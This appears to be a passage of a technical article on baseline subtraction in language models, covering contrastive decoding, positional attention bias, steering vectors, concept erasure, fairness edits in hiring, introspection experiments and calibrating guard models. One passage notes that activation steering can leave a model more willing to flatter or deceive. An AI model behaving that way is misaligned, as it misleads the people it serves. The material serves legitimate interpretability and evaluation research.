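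The paper overstates the cutoff's contribution by crediting it with nearly all the improvement over regular sampling. On the random COCO questions, the cutoff alone raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, and the full method reached 87.8%. The shift toward "Yes" probably accounts for much of the rest. But switching from sampling to greedy decoding alone gave 87.1%, most of the improvement that Leng and colleagues reported.

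### Does the subtraction carry any information?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* whether the subtraction does anything that a constant offset could not. On 9,000 COCO questions from POPE, visual contrastive decoding raised LLaVA's log-odds of "Yes" by an average of 3.60 when the model had correctly said "Yes" and 3.32 when it had said "Yes" to an absent object. A correction aimed at hallucination should have lowered the log-odds in the second case.

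They next replaced each question's correction with the average over all the questions, which was 1.23. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5%, so the differences between the questions' corrections had been lowering it. The best constant they found, 0.84, gave 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for no correction. They chose that constant using the same questions, but since they fitted only one number to 9,000 questions, this can't have inflated the accuracy much. On this test, a fixed subtraction worked better than a per-input one and needed no second run.

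They also tested captioning on newer models. The table shows the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the cutoff alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

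Adding the subtraction to the cutoff made the captions worse on all three models. When Bendre and colleagues kept the cutoff but replaced the subtraction with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's figure was 51.4%, which was also better than with the real subtraction.

Another of their results is less convincing because it comes from a biased sample. In LLaVA's captions, the correction had raised the scores of 66.5% of the hallucinated object words, but a word with a raised score is more likely to end up in the caption. Among the top ten candidates at each step, whether or not the model wrote them, the correction raised the scores of 49.7% of the hallucinated words and 53.3% of the real ones, which is close to no effect either way.

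A related method, self-introspective decoding (SID), did better on this measure. Its null keeps only the parts of the picture that received little attention in the model's early layers. SID raised 58.7% of the real words and 38.8% of the hallucinated ones, which suggests that a better null might make the subtraction work.

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replying to the critique. It isolates the subtraction by asking a model to choose among five objects, with no cutoff and no earlier text for the correction to alter. As in the two-token example, the correction favours the right object over a wrong one only if the picture raises the right object's logit more, relative to the null. The main results come from LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 pictures with one right answer each. The model scored 71.1% without correction.

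| Null | Correction favours the right object | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Accuracy at a = 1 | Accuracy at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy picture | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Parts with little attention (SID) | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Attention-based change to the picture's internal representation (AvisC) | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

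The noisy picture fails here too, which supports Yin and colleagues' criticism of the method they faulted most. But their broader claim that contrastive decoding can't reduce hallucination looks too strong. SID and AvisC improved accuracy on all four models that Chen and colleagues tested, whether questions had one right answer or several. On POPE, AvisC also detected more of the objects that were present and gave fewer "Yes" answers about absent ones, and a shift toward "Yes" could not produce both changes.

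The table also shows that tripling a, which strengthens the correction, helped the two methods that nearly always pushed the right way and hurt the two that didn't. The average push is a poor guide to whether a stronger correction is safe. SID's average push was over three times as large as the misleading instruction's, but its mistakes were also large.

The misleading instruction worked well with LLaVA but lowered the larger InstructBLIP model's score from 21.8% to 12.8%. That model started barely above the 20% expected from guessing, so AvisC's improvement to 39.8% may come partly from cancelling a preference for certain options. The tests are also limited because all the models date from 2023 and choosing one object is easier to correct than writing a caption. On captions, SID still did worse than greedy decoding in Bendre and colleagues' tests.

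### A dummy document at each position

Search-based systems often give a model ten or twenty documents at once, and models tend to overlook the ones in the middle. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, traced this to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Documents at the beginning and end received more attention even after the researchers shuffled them. They modelled the attention to a document at position k as

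attention(document, k) = relevance(document) + bias(k) + noise

To measure the bias, they put a dummy document at each position in turn and recorded the attention it received. Subtracting that from the attention to the real document at the same position leaves

relevance(document) − relevance(dummy)

The dummy document can be relevant, because its relevance lowers every document's result by the same amount and so doesn't affect comparisons between documents. This makes it a safer null than "N/A" in a film-review prompt. The reference also depends only on the position, so subtracting it can't remove any of the real document's relevance.

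The subtraction assumes that a document's relevance and position contribute additively to the attention it receives. If they do, the gap in attention between two documents should be the same whichever position both are placed in. Hsieh and colleagues measured these gaps at pairs of positions, using prompts with 20 documents and the open model Vicuna-7B, and found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the gaps at the two positions. They also tested a weaker condition, that the order stays the same even if the size of the gap changes. The document that received more attention at one position also received more at another in 72% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The position that gave one document more attention also gave a different document more attention in 83% of cases.

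This moderately supports a shared positional bias, but it doesn't establish that the bias is additive. A rank correlation can stay high even if every gap shrinks by half in the middle of the prompt. A version of the model that multiplies relevance and position did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.75, so the data don't show whether to subtract or divide.

The correction still worked well. When the right document was in the middle of 20, ranking by raw attention put it in the top three 20.5% of the time, little better than the 15% expected by chance. Ranking by corrected attention did so 68.3% of the time. Hsieh and colleagues then used the corrected values to redistribute the model's attention among the documents while keeping the total the same. Across two models and two question sets, this raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points when the right document was in the middle, and it helped in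 22 of 24 comparisons overall. The correction needs an extra model run for every document position.

They acknowledge that the positional bias may be useful for some tasks. If a search engine lists its best result first, extra attention to the first document works as a rough prior, and subtracting it discards the information in the search engine's ranking.

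## Subtracting a baseline from a model's internal activations

Besides the attention weights that Hsieh and colleagues corrected, researchers also correct the activations a model passes between its layers as it computes its answer. In GPT-2 XL, each token has 1,600 activations at every layer, which together mark a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. Traits such as sentiment or topic often correspond roughly to directions in this space. Researchers add or remove one of these directions, called a steering vector, to change what the model writes.

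A common recipe, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also follows, is to run the model on texts that have the trait, average the activations at one layer, and subtract a baseline:

v = average activations on texts with the trait − baseline

To steer the model, a researcher multiplies v by a strength c and adds the result to the activations h, which gives h + c × v.

The word "baseline" has two other uses in this work. It can mean the value a researcher leaves in place of a removed trait, or what a researcher compares the steered model with when testing a steering vector. A good choice of one baseline does not make up for a bad choice of another.

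### What to subtract when building the vector

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs only two short prompts. They ran GPT-2 XL on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a number that sets the strength of the steering and added the result to the activations for a user's prompt, starting at the first token. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

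When Turner and colleagues replaced "Hate" with a blank prompt, the continuation was as abusive as before. A simplified example illustrates a possible reason. Suppose activations have two numbers, the first for emotional intensity and the second for sentiment, and that "Love" is (5, 2), "Hate" is (5, −2) and a blank is (0, 0). "Love" minus "Hate" is (0, 4), which is pure sentiment. "Love" minus a blank is (5, 2), which is mostly intensity, so adding it to "I hate you because" may just make the insult worse. The failed attempt is only one example, though, and its failure may be partly due to the choice of layer. It used layer 10, whereas Turner and colleagues found that the "Love" vector worked best at layer 6.

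A blank input worked well as the baseline for topics. Subtracting its activations from those for "weddings" gave a vector that made GPT-2 XL mention weddings more often. At the best layer, the share of completions that did so rose from about 2% to over 90%. Repeated spaces worked best as the blank, while the end-of-document marker worked "notably poorly".

Many traits have no obvious opposite, and a blank prompt is a poor match for a whole collection of texts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average activations over a sample of general training text. They describe the activations for a text with the trait as

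x = αf + b + noise

where f is the direction of the trait, α is its strength in that text, and b is an offset that all texts share. Averaging over many texts removes most of the noise and leaves αf + b. The average over general text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves αf.

The subtraction matters because b can be much larger than the trait. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the shared offset and the genre, with genre positive for fantasy and negative for sport. General text averages (10, 0), fantasy stories average (10, 2) and sports stories average (10, −2). Without the subtraction, the fantasy and sports vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.92. Adding the fantasy vector would shift the genre by 2 but also add 10 to the offset, doubling it. After subtracting (10, 0), the vectors are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which point in opposite directions.

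Jorgensen and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL when they listed the words closest to each vector. Without centring, the top five words were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sport: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", the science fiction list included "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

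They also tested vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. With GPT-J, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring did not help at every layer, and the layers' offsets did not seem to predict where it would help, so a shared offset is probably only part of the explanation.

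Subtracting a baseline leaves every difference between the two sets of texts, intended or not. Subtracting activations on general web text from those on fantasy stories gives a vector that captures "story" as well as "fantasy". Stories from other genres would be a closer match, like a chemist's matrix blank, which contains everything in the sample except the substance being measured. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) points out that earlier work usually treated the source texts and token positions as details of the set-up, and varies them while keeping the rest of the method fixed.

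### What value to leave behind

To remove a trait, a researcher can set the activations' value in its direction to a chosen number m:

h′ = h − (h · u − m) u

As before, u is a direction of length 1 and h · u is the value in that direction. The simplest choice is to set this value to m = 0. Suppose the value averages 11 for texts about women and 9 for texts about men. Setting it to either 0 or 10 removes the difference, but 0 changes the value for every text by about 10, while 10 changes it for a typical text by only about 1. The later layers have always received values near 10, so zero is an extreme input for them.

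Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, show that this matters in practice. Methods that treat zero as the absence of a concept can sometimes make a model write nonsense, while a method that allows a nonzero reference steers it successfully. They call the second approach affine concept editing. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant.)

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest edit that hides a trait from every linear classifier, meaning one that adds up the activations with fixed weights. They prove that the trait is hidden in this sense exactly when all groups have the same average activations. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average, so if the averages coincide, the classifier can do no better on average than one that ignores the activations. The edit that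 achieves this with the least squared change is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over all texts. W rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated, P keeps only the part in which the groups differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula uses x − μ, so a text with average activations does not change.

A two-number example shows what the rescaling adds. Suppose the groups differ only in the first number, which averages 10. The second averages 0 and carries other information. Both numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The table shows three ways to edit the activations (11, 1).

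| Edit to the first number | Result | Average squared change over all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | (0, 1) | 101 |
| Set to its mean | (10, 1) | 1 |
| LEACE | (10.6, 1) | 0.64 |

All three remove the difference between the groups. LEACE replaces the first number with the value the second number predicts, 10 + 0.6 × 1, so it keeps the information the two share. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that setting a direction to zero is a special case of LEACE when the activations average zero and are already rescaled in this way.

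More than one mean could serve as the baseline. If 90% of texts belong to a group that averages 9 and 10% to a group that averages 11, the overall mean is 9.2 and the midpoint between the groups is 10. LEACE uses the overall mean, which reflects how common each group is, while the midpoint weights the groups equally. Users of label corrections face the same choice between true and equal base rates.

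To test how much the edit damages a model, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several models. The table shows LLaMA-7B's prediction error in bits per byte of text.

| Edit | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Remove the same number of random directions | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| Older method with no mean term or adjustment for correlations | 3.24 |

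Removing random directions did no harm, so the rise under LEACE reflects what the directions it removed contained. The older method left the model worse at predicting words than a guess based on word frequency alone (2.90). A researcher who used only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. The older method lacks two features of LEACE, so the comparison does not show how much of the extra damage came from ignoring the mean.

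### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied affine concept editing to hiring decisions. They gave models 111 real résumés for jobs in information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé appeared under names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, so any difference in interview rates was due to the name. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

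With simple prompts, the four open models they tested had a race gap of less than 2 percentage points. The gap grew when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With such details, across all models, including commercial ones, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

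The correction for the open models has four steps:

1. Run the model on a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, and average its activations at each layer for each race and gender.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction for race and one for gender.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' averages along each direction.
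4. While the model reads a résumé, shift the value in each direction to the midpoint, at every token and every layer.

Afterwards, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from artificial scenarios but still worked on real résumés. In early trials, setting the directions to zero also worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Gemma-3's activations are unusually large, which may be why zero was a poor reference for these models.

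The next table shows the midpoint version's side effects on general knowledge, measured by MMLU accuracy, and on the share of candidates accepted with realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

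Correcting bias cannot explain all of the increase in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, though Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in acceptance primarily reflect it. If the acceptance rates of two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one raises the average by 6 points. Closing a race gap and a gender gap of that size in the same way would raise it by at most 12 points, but acceptance rose by 13.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient toward everyone. With simple prompts, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points, so a test using only those prompts would have missed this.

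### When removal deletes wanted information

Removing a direction also removes any legitimate information that lies along it. Suppose one direction encodes only profession, with +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. If 80% of the women in the data are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, women average +0.6 in this direction and men average −0.6. LEACE removes this difference as information about gender. If the model encodes profession nowhere else, the edit gives everyone the same value, and no classifier can tell nurses from surgeons. Yet men and women in the same profession already had the same value before the edit, so there was no gender bias within either profession.

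In practice the overlap is often only partial. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at identifying each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly identified the profession of women and men in the same job fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158.

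The gap can return because LEACE equalises the averages for women and men overall, but not necessarily within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) separates these two goals and studies a version that equalises the averages within each task category. It also notes that some linear scores can still be informative about gender when the averages are equal, if the measure is AUROC, which depends on how individuals rank.

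Another method, SPLINCE, removes the linear information about the unwanted trait while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label the user wants to predict. It can't do both when the trait and the label lie along exactly the same direction in the activations, as in the example of nurses and surgeons. The user then has to decide whether removing the trait or preserving the label matters more.

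The hiring study contains a milder case. Karvonen and Marks removed the candidates' names and added membership of an alumni network from one of four colleges, two historically Black and two mostly White. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the same correction removed most of that gap. The colleges had broadly comparable academic standing, so closing the gap was reasonable. If one group of colleges had offered better training for the job, the correction might also have removed some of the information about that difference.

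### What to compare the steered model with

The simplest comparison is with the same model without steering. Turner and colleagues asked the open model OPT to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. It did so 56.4% of the time with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector and 44.5% of the time without it, so steering raised the rate by only 11.9 percentage points.

To test whether a vector's direction matters, researchers add a random vector of the same length and compare the effects. Comparing only with an unsteered model isn't enough, because any large change to the activations might alter the text. Turner and colleagues ran this test on a vector built from "Anger" minus "Calm". Random vectors of equal length had little visible effect on what GPT-2 XL wrote, although they changed its next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. This suggests that the anger vector's effect comes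 from its direction. A random vector ten times as long did noticeably change the output, so the control has to match the strength the researcher uses.

For a user, the most important comparison is with plain prompting, since asking the model for a trait is easier than editing its activations. On OPT, steering lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.134 to 0.112, while prompting raised it to 0.200. But newer models trained to follow instructions are much easier to prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for working 500 concepts into the answers of instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated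 zero on any of them scores zero overall.

Prompting averaged 0.894, while steering with a difference of averages scored 0.239. Stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well. The same vectors detected concepts slightly better than prompting did, with an AUROC of 0.942 against 0.929, so a direction that identifies a trait well may still be a poor way to control it. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from unlabelled text, scored 0.165 for steering, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this result.

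The choice of baseline may have made these vectors less effective. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write the texts that contained each concept, but took the baseline texts from the Gemma model they wanted to steer. The vectors therefore include differences between the two models' writing as well as the concept. A better-matched baseline might have raised the score, but the score would have to almost quadruple to reach that of prompting.

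### Averages can hide inputs that move the wrong way

All of these comparisons use averages, which can look good even when steering fails on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. They built each vector from closely matched pairs, in which the same question ended with either the answer that showed the trait or the one that didn't. They then varied the steering strength λ and measured how quickly the log-odds of the trait's answer rose. For each question x, this amounts to fitting

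log-odds(x) = s₀(x) + λ k(x)

where s₀(x) is the log-odds without steering and k(x) is the effect of the vector on that question.

The effect varied widely. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative k(x), so steering toward the trait made the model less likely to choose it on those questions. If 55% of questions have an effect of +2 and 45% have an effect of −1, the average is +0.65, and the vector would look successful if only the average were reported.

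Part of the variation came from the answer format. On some datasets, the models were easier to steer when the answer showing the trait was "Yes" or had a particular letter. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and words when they built the vectors, so this was not a simple error in the data. They point out that calibrating the logits can't fix it. Subtracting a null reading changes s₀(x) but not k(x). A subtraction is valid only if the offset adds the same amount to every score, and a steering vector often doesn't meet the equivalent condition.

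The test prompts also matter. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), many behaviours don't appear on neutral text because nothing in it elicits them. A steered model may respond normally to a question about the weather and still have become more willing to flatter or deceive. The paper therefore uses prompts that give a behaviour a chance to appear without naming it.

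### Separating detection from a lean toward "yes"

Researchers have used steering vectors to study whether models can detect changes to their own activations, and the interpretation of the results depends on the comparison used. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) added vectors for known concepts, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told the model that "thoughts" might be injected artificially and checked whether it reported one. On some trials, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injection and named the concept.

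Trials without an injection measure how often the model reports one anyway. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits a model with introspective awareness only if it reports injections more often when one is present. The models it tested detected a moderate share of injections and had a false-alarm rate of 0%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the document clearly did not just make the model answer "yes" to everything.

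However, trials without an injection cannot reveal a lean that the injection itself creates. A large vector might disrupt the model and push it toward "yes" on any question. *Introspection or confusion?* found that an open model always answered "No" without steering and sometimes answered "Yes" with it, but that random vectors had a similar effect. The post recommends asking the steered model control questions, such as whether it believes that 1 + 1 = 3. The evidence for detection is then

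(rise in log-odds of "yes" on the injection question) − (rise on the control question)

The log-odds matter because a large shift may not change a confident answer. Suppose an injection adds 5 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If the model starts at −2 on the question about injected thoughts, its probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 95%. If it starts at −10 on the arithmetic question, the probability rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, and it still answers "no" almost every time. Counting answers would suggest that the model had detected the injection, even though the shift was the same on both questions. *Introspection or entropy?* makes this comparison with logits in open models, and presents evidence that the models do not meet the paper's conditions for introspection.

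Lindsey asked Claude unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and found no rise in "yes" under steering. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this check on a Qwen and a Llama model, with 750 steered trials per question. Among the questions each model normally answered "no", only one per model showed a clear rise in "yes". For Llama, it was whether snakes have eyelids, at 11.2%. In the logits, steering tended to favour "no" on these questions, so there was no sign of a hidden shift toward "yes" either.

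Lederman and Mahowald found far higher rates of "yes" when the absurd control questions were worded more like the introspection prompt. A question about snakes omits most of what could bias the answer to that prompt, just as a reagent blank omits most of what could interfere with a urine test. Their findings rule out a general tendency to say "yes" in these two models, but not a narrower tendency to say "yes" to odd questions about the model's own state.

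Naming the injected concept is stronger evidence that a model noticed the injection than saying "yes", because a bias toward "yes" doesn't help the model name the right concept. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of the 3.17 bits that perfect identification would give. But injecting a vector for "ocean" may make the model more likely to say "ocean" whatever the question is. Macar and colleagues therefore measure identification separately, by writing the start of the model's answer as though it had already detected something. If the model names the concept just as often in that condition, the correct name alone is not evidence that it noticed the injection.

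## Testing whether a correction removed signal

Researchers who steer a model need control questions to tell a real effect from a general push toward "yes", and subtracting a null response requires similar checks. The five tests below are ordered from least to most effort. The first requires one more null input, and the last requires human labels.

An invented example runs through all five, and its numbers are only illustrative. A platform uses a language model to sort comments into "violation" and "allowed", and 10% of its comments are violations. Scores are log-odds of "violation", so a negative score favours "allowed". The platform's team has three null readings:

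| Null input | Log-odds of "violation" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | −1.8 | 14% |
| Random English words | −1.4 | 20% |
| Random words from the platform's comments | −1.0 | 27% |

Real readings can vary far more between models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guard models, which are language models trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. When the message was a single space, the probability of "safe" ranged from 29.4% to 99.5% across six of these models.

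### Test 1: Correct a second null input

Subtracting a null input's response from itself always gives zero, so the check needs a different null input. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2014 method for measuring metals has a similar rule. If a laboratory sets its zero with a single blank, it must run a second blank, which must read below half the lowest concentration the laboratory can reliably measure.

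Text has no standard limit like this, so the user should pick one in advance, such as the smallest shift that would change an unacceptable number of labels. Suppose the team uses the score for "N/A" as its zero. Random English words then score −1.4 − (−1.8) = +0.4, so the correction removed most of their bias but overshot slightly. Random words from the comments score +0.8. The overshoot is larger for the text that most resembles real comments, which is a reason not to rely on "N/A" alone.

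### Test 2: Compare the spread with the correction

The EPA tells laboratories not to subtract the result of a single method blank, because one value is not a statistical estimate. With several readings, a user can check whether their average is large compared with its own error. Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999), in *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, use a test of this kind to decide whether a correction factor differs from 1. For an offset, the same test is

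|average reading| / standard error > t

where t depends on the number of readings. The team's readings average −1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error is 0.4/√3, or 0.23, and the ratio is 6.1. For three readings and 95% confidence, t is 4.3, so the offset passes. The formula for partial subtraction would remove 97% of it. Readings of −2.4, −1.4 and −0.4 have the same average but a ratio of only 2.4, and they would fail.

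The first two tests show only that the null inputs agree. A meaningless comment breaks no rule, so "allowed" is arguably the right answer to all three, and the model's lean towards it may be sound judgement. Liu and colleagues treat a guard model's response to a space as bias, yet they also write that models should logically label a blank reply "safe".

In one experiment, guard models judged a blank reply to a user's message. Three versions of Meta's Llama-Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% to 63% when the user's message was harmless and 16% to 29% when it was harmful. No single offset fits both cases, so anyone whose prompt has several parts should measure the response to a blank part with different content in the other parts.

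### Test 3: Add known content

A correction could pass both tests and still remove most of the signal, because null inputs contain little signal to remove. Chemists check for such losses with spike recovery. They add a known amount of a compound to a sample and measure how much of it they find. They use a matrix blank if one is available. Otherwise, they split an ordinary sample and add the compound to one portion. Suppose the plain portion reads 4 units and the portion with 10 extra units reads 12. The reading rose by 8, so the recovery is 80%, and the corrected result for the sample is 4/0.8, or 5 units.

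Thompson and colleagues warn that a spike can be easier to recover than the compound already in the sample, which may be more firmly bound, so the corrected result is still too low. Recovery can also depend on the amount. If the container's walls retain a small fixed quantity, the laboratory may lose nearly all of a trace but hardly any of a large dose. Thompson and colleagues suggest measuring recovery in at least ten varied materials.

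Standard addition uses the same idea to calibrate an instrument on the sample itself. Write the reading as

reading = k × amount + b

where k is the instrument's sensitivity in that sample and b is a constant offset. Adding a known quantity a raises the reading by k × a, whatever b is. The increase therefore reveals k, but b cancels out. Suppose k is 0.8, b is 2 and the true amount is 5, so the sample reads 6. Adding 10 units raises the reading to 14, and the increase of 8 gives the right sensitivity. But dividing the original reading by 0.8 gives 7.5 units instead of 5.

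Ellison and Thompson (2008), in *Standard additions*, call this the method's most important limitation. Blanks have the opposite limitation, so a laboratory that may have both errors needs a blank and a spike. The Royal Society of Chemistry brief *Standard additions* (Analytical Methods Committee, 2009) recommends adding at least five times the original amount where possible. One level of addition is enough if the laboratory knows the response is linear. A language-model user seldom knows that, so adding both mild and strong content is safer.

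Astronomers run this test with artificial planets, as Pueyo did with Hubble data. Ruffio, Macintosh and colleagues (2017), in *Improving and Assessing Planet Sensitivity of the GPI Exoplanet Survey*, had images of 330 stars but too few real planets to test their software on. They added simulated planets to the images before subtracting the stars' speckles, and then calculated

throughput = brightness recovered / brightness injected

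They used two typical sets of images and placed 35 planets around the star at each distance they tested. When they allowed reference images that overlapped more with the planet, self-subtraction increased and throughput fell quickly toward zero. When the analysis included a model of the loss, throughput stayed close to 1 except at the most extreme settings. Planets were easiest to detect at an intermediate setting, so a correction can be worthwhile even if it loses some signal.

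Nobody knows how many units of log-odds a threat should add to a comment's score. A user can still measure how much of the model's response survives:

recovery = rise in corrected score / rise in original score

For a fixed subtraction, recovery is always 100%, because the same number is subtracted from the score before and after the addition. Like standard addition, the recovery test can't show whether that number is right. It is useful when the reference changes with each input.

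Suppose the team also tries using each comment's own words, in shuffled order, as its reference. They add a threat to 20 allowed comments, and the original log-odds rise by 4.0 on average. The reference log-odds rise by 2.8, because the shuffled text still contains the threatening words. The corrected score therefore rises by only 1.2, a recovery of 30%. If recovery varies between comments with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20/√20, or 4.5 points, so the loss is clearly real. The recovery is also well below the 75% to 125% that the EPA accepts for metals. The team drops the shuffled reference and continues with the fixed subtraction.

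Adding harmless content is a useful control. When Liu and colleagues replaced the single space with the word "unsafe", Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, while that of another guard model, WildGuard, fell only from 99.5% to 92.0%. In log-odds the two shifts are similar, at 2.6 for Llama-Guard and 2.9 for WildGuard. The word "unsafe" alone breaks no rule, so when adding a threat raises a model's probability of "unsafe", the rise may partly reflect one alarming word.

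### Test 4: Compare rankings and errors

This test needs labels, so the team draws 100 comments at random and has people label them. The table groups the comments by the model's original score.

| Original log-odds | Probability of "violation" | Allowed comments | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95% | 0 | 3 |
| +1 | 73% | 2 | 3 |
| −1 | 27% | 9 | 3 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 19 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 60 | 0 |

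AUROC measures ranking, so it is the first thing to compare. It is 0.95 both before and after the correction, because subtracting a fixed amount can't change the ranking when there are two labels. A change would have meant a mistake in the code.

The labels do change. Subtracting −1.4 adds 1.4 to every score, so the 12 comments at −1 become violations.

| | Original | After full subtraction | Always "allowed" |
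|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False alarms | 2 of 90 | 11 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 88% | 90% |
| Balanced error | 21% | 11% | 50% |

The last column shows that accuracy is not enough, because a program that allows every comment is more accurate than the corrected model. On a balanced test set, the program would score 50%, and Guo and Yuan point out that accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that guesses.

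They looked for such models by checking whether the average log-odds was more than 3 away from zero. Of the cases this rule flagged, 92.5% were badly lopsided, and it caught 84.7% of all such cases. But their test sets were balanced, whereas violations are rare on the platform and its scores average −3.6, so the rule would flag a model that works well there. When violations are rare, a better test is to compare how often the model gives each label with that label's true share.

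Reading some of the raw answers also helps. In one of Guo and Yuan's tests, a model answered "ancient" to all 200 queries, but the scoring program recorded none of these answers because the model's vocabulary splits the word into two tokens.

The team's sample is small, so its results are uncertain. Of the 12 labels that changed, 3 became right and 9 became wrong, so accuracy fell by 6 points. The standard error of that loss is √(12 − 6²/100)/100, or 3.4 points, so the loss could be due to chance. The share of violations found is even less certain, because the sample contains only ten violations. Its 95% interval is 31% to 83% before the correction and 60% to 98% after it.

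A fixed subtraction shifts every score equally, but it can still affect groups unequally if one group has more comments near the threshold. Suppose 30 of the 90 allowed comments are in Spanish and 60 are in English. The correction raises the number of false alarms from 1 to 7 in Spanish (23%) and from 1 to 4 in English (7%). The 17-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so the team should label more Spanish comments before using the correction.

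If the labelled comments don't have the platform's mix of violations, the team can reweight the results:

accuracy = 0.1 × share of violations found + 0.9 × share of allowed comments left alone

Results from Liu and colleagues show how misleading a test set with an unusual mix of safe and harmful messages can be. Correcting WildGuard using its response to a space lowered its calibration error from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data. The model had rated the space 99.5% safe, so after the correction it labelled a message "safe" only if it had rated that message more than 99.5% safe. This strong shift toward "unsafe" did no damage on HarmBench because every message there is harmful.

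The correction lowered the other five models' average calibration error on users' messages as a whole by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's by 9.7. When the models judged AI replies, the correction raised the error for seven of nine.

### Test 5: Check the offset against labels

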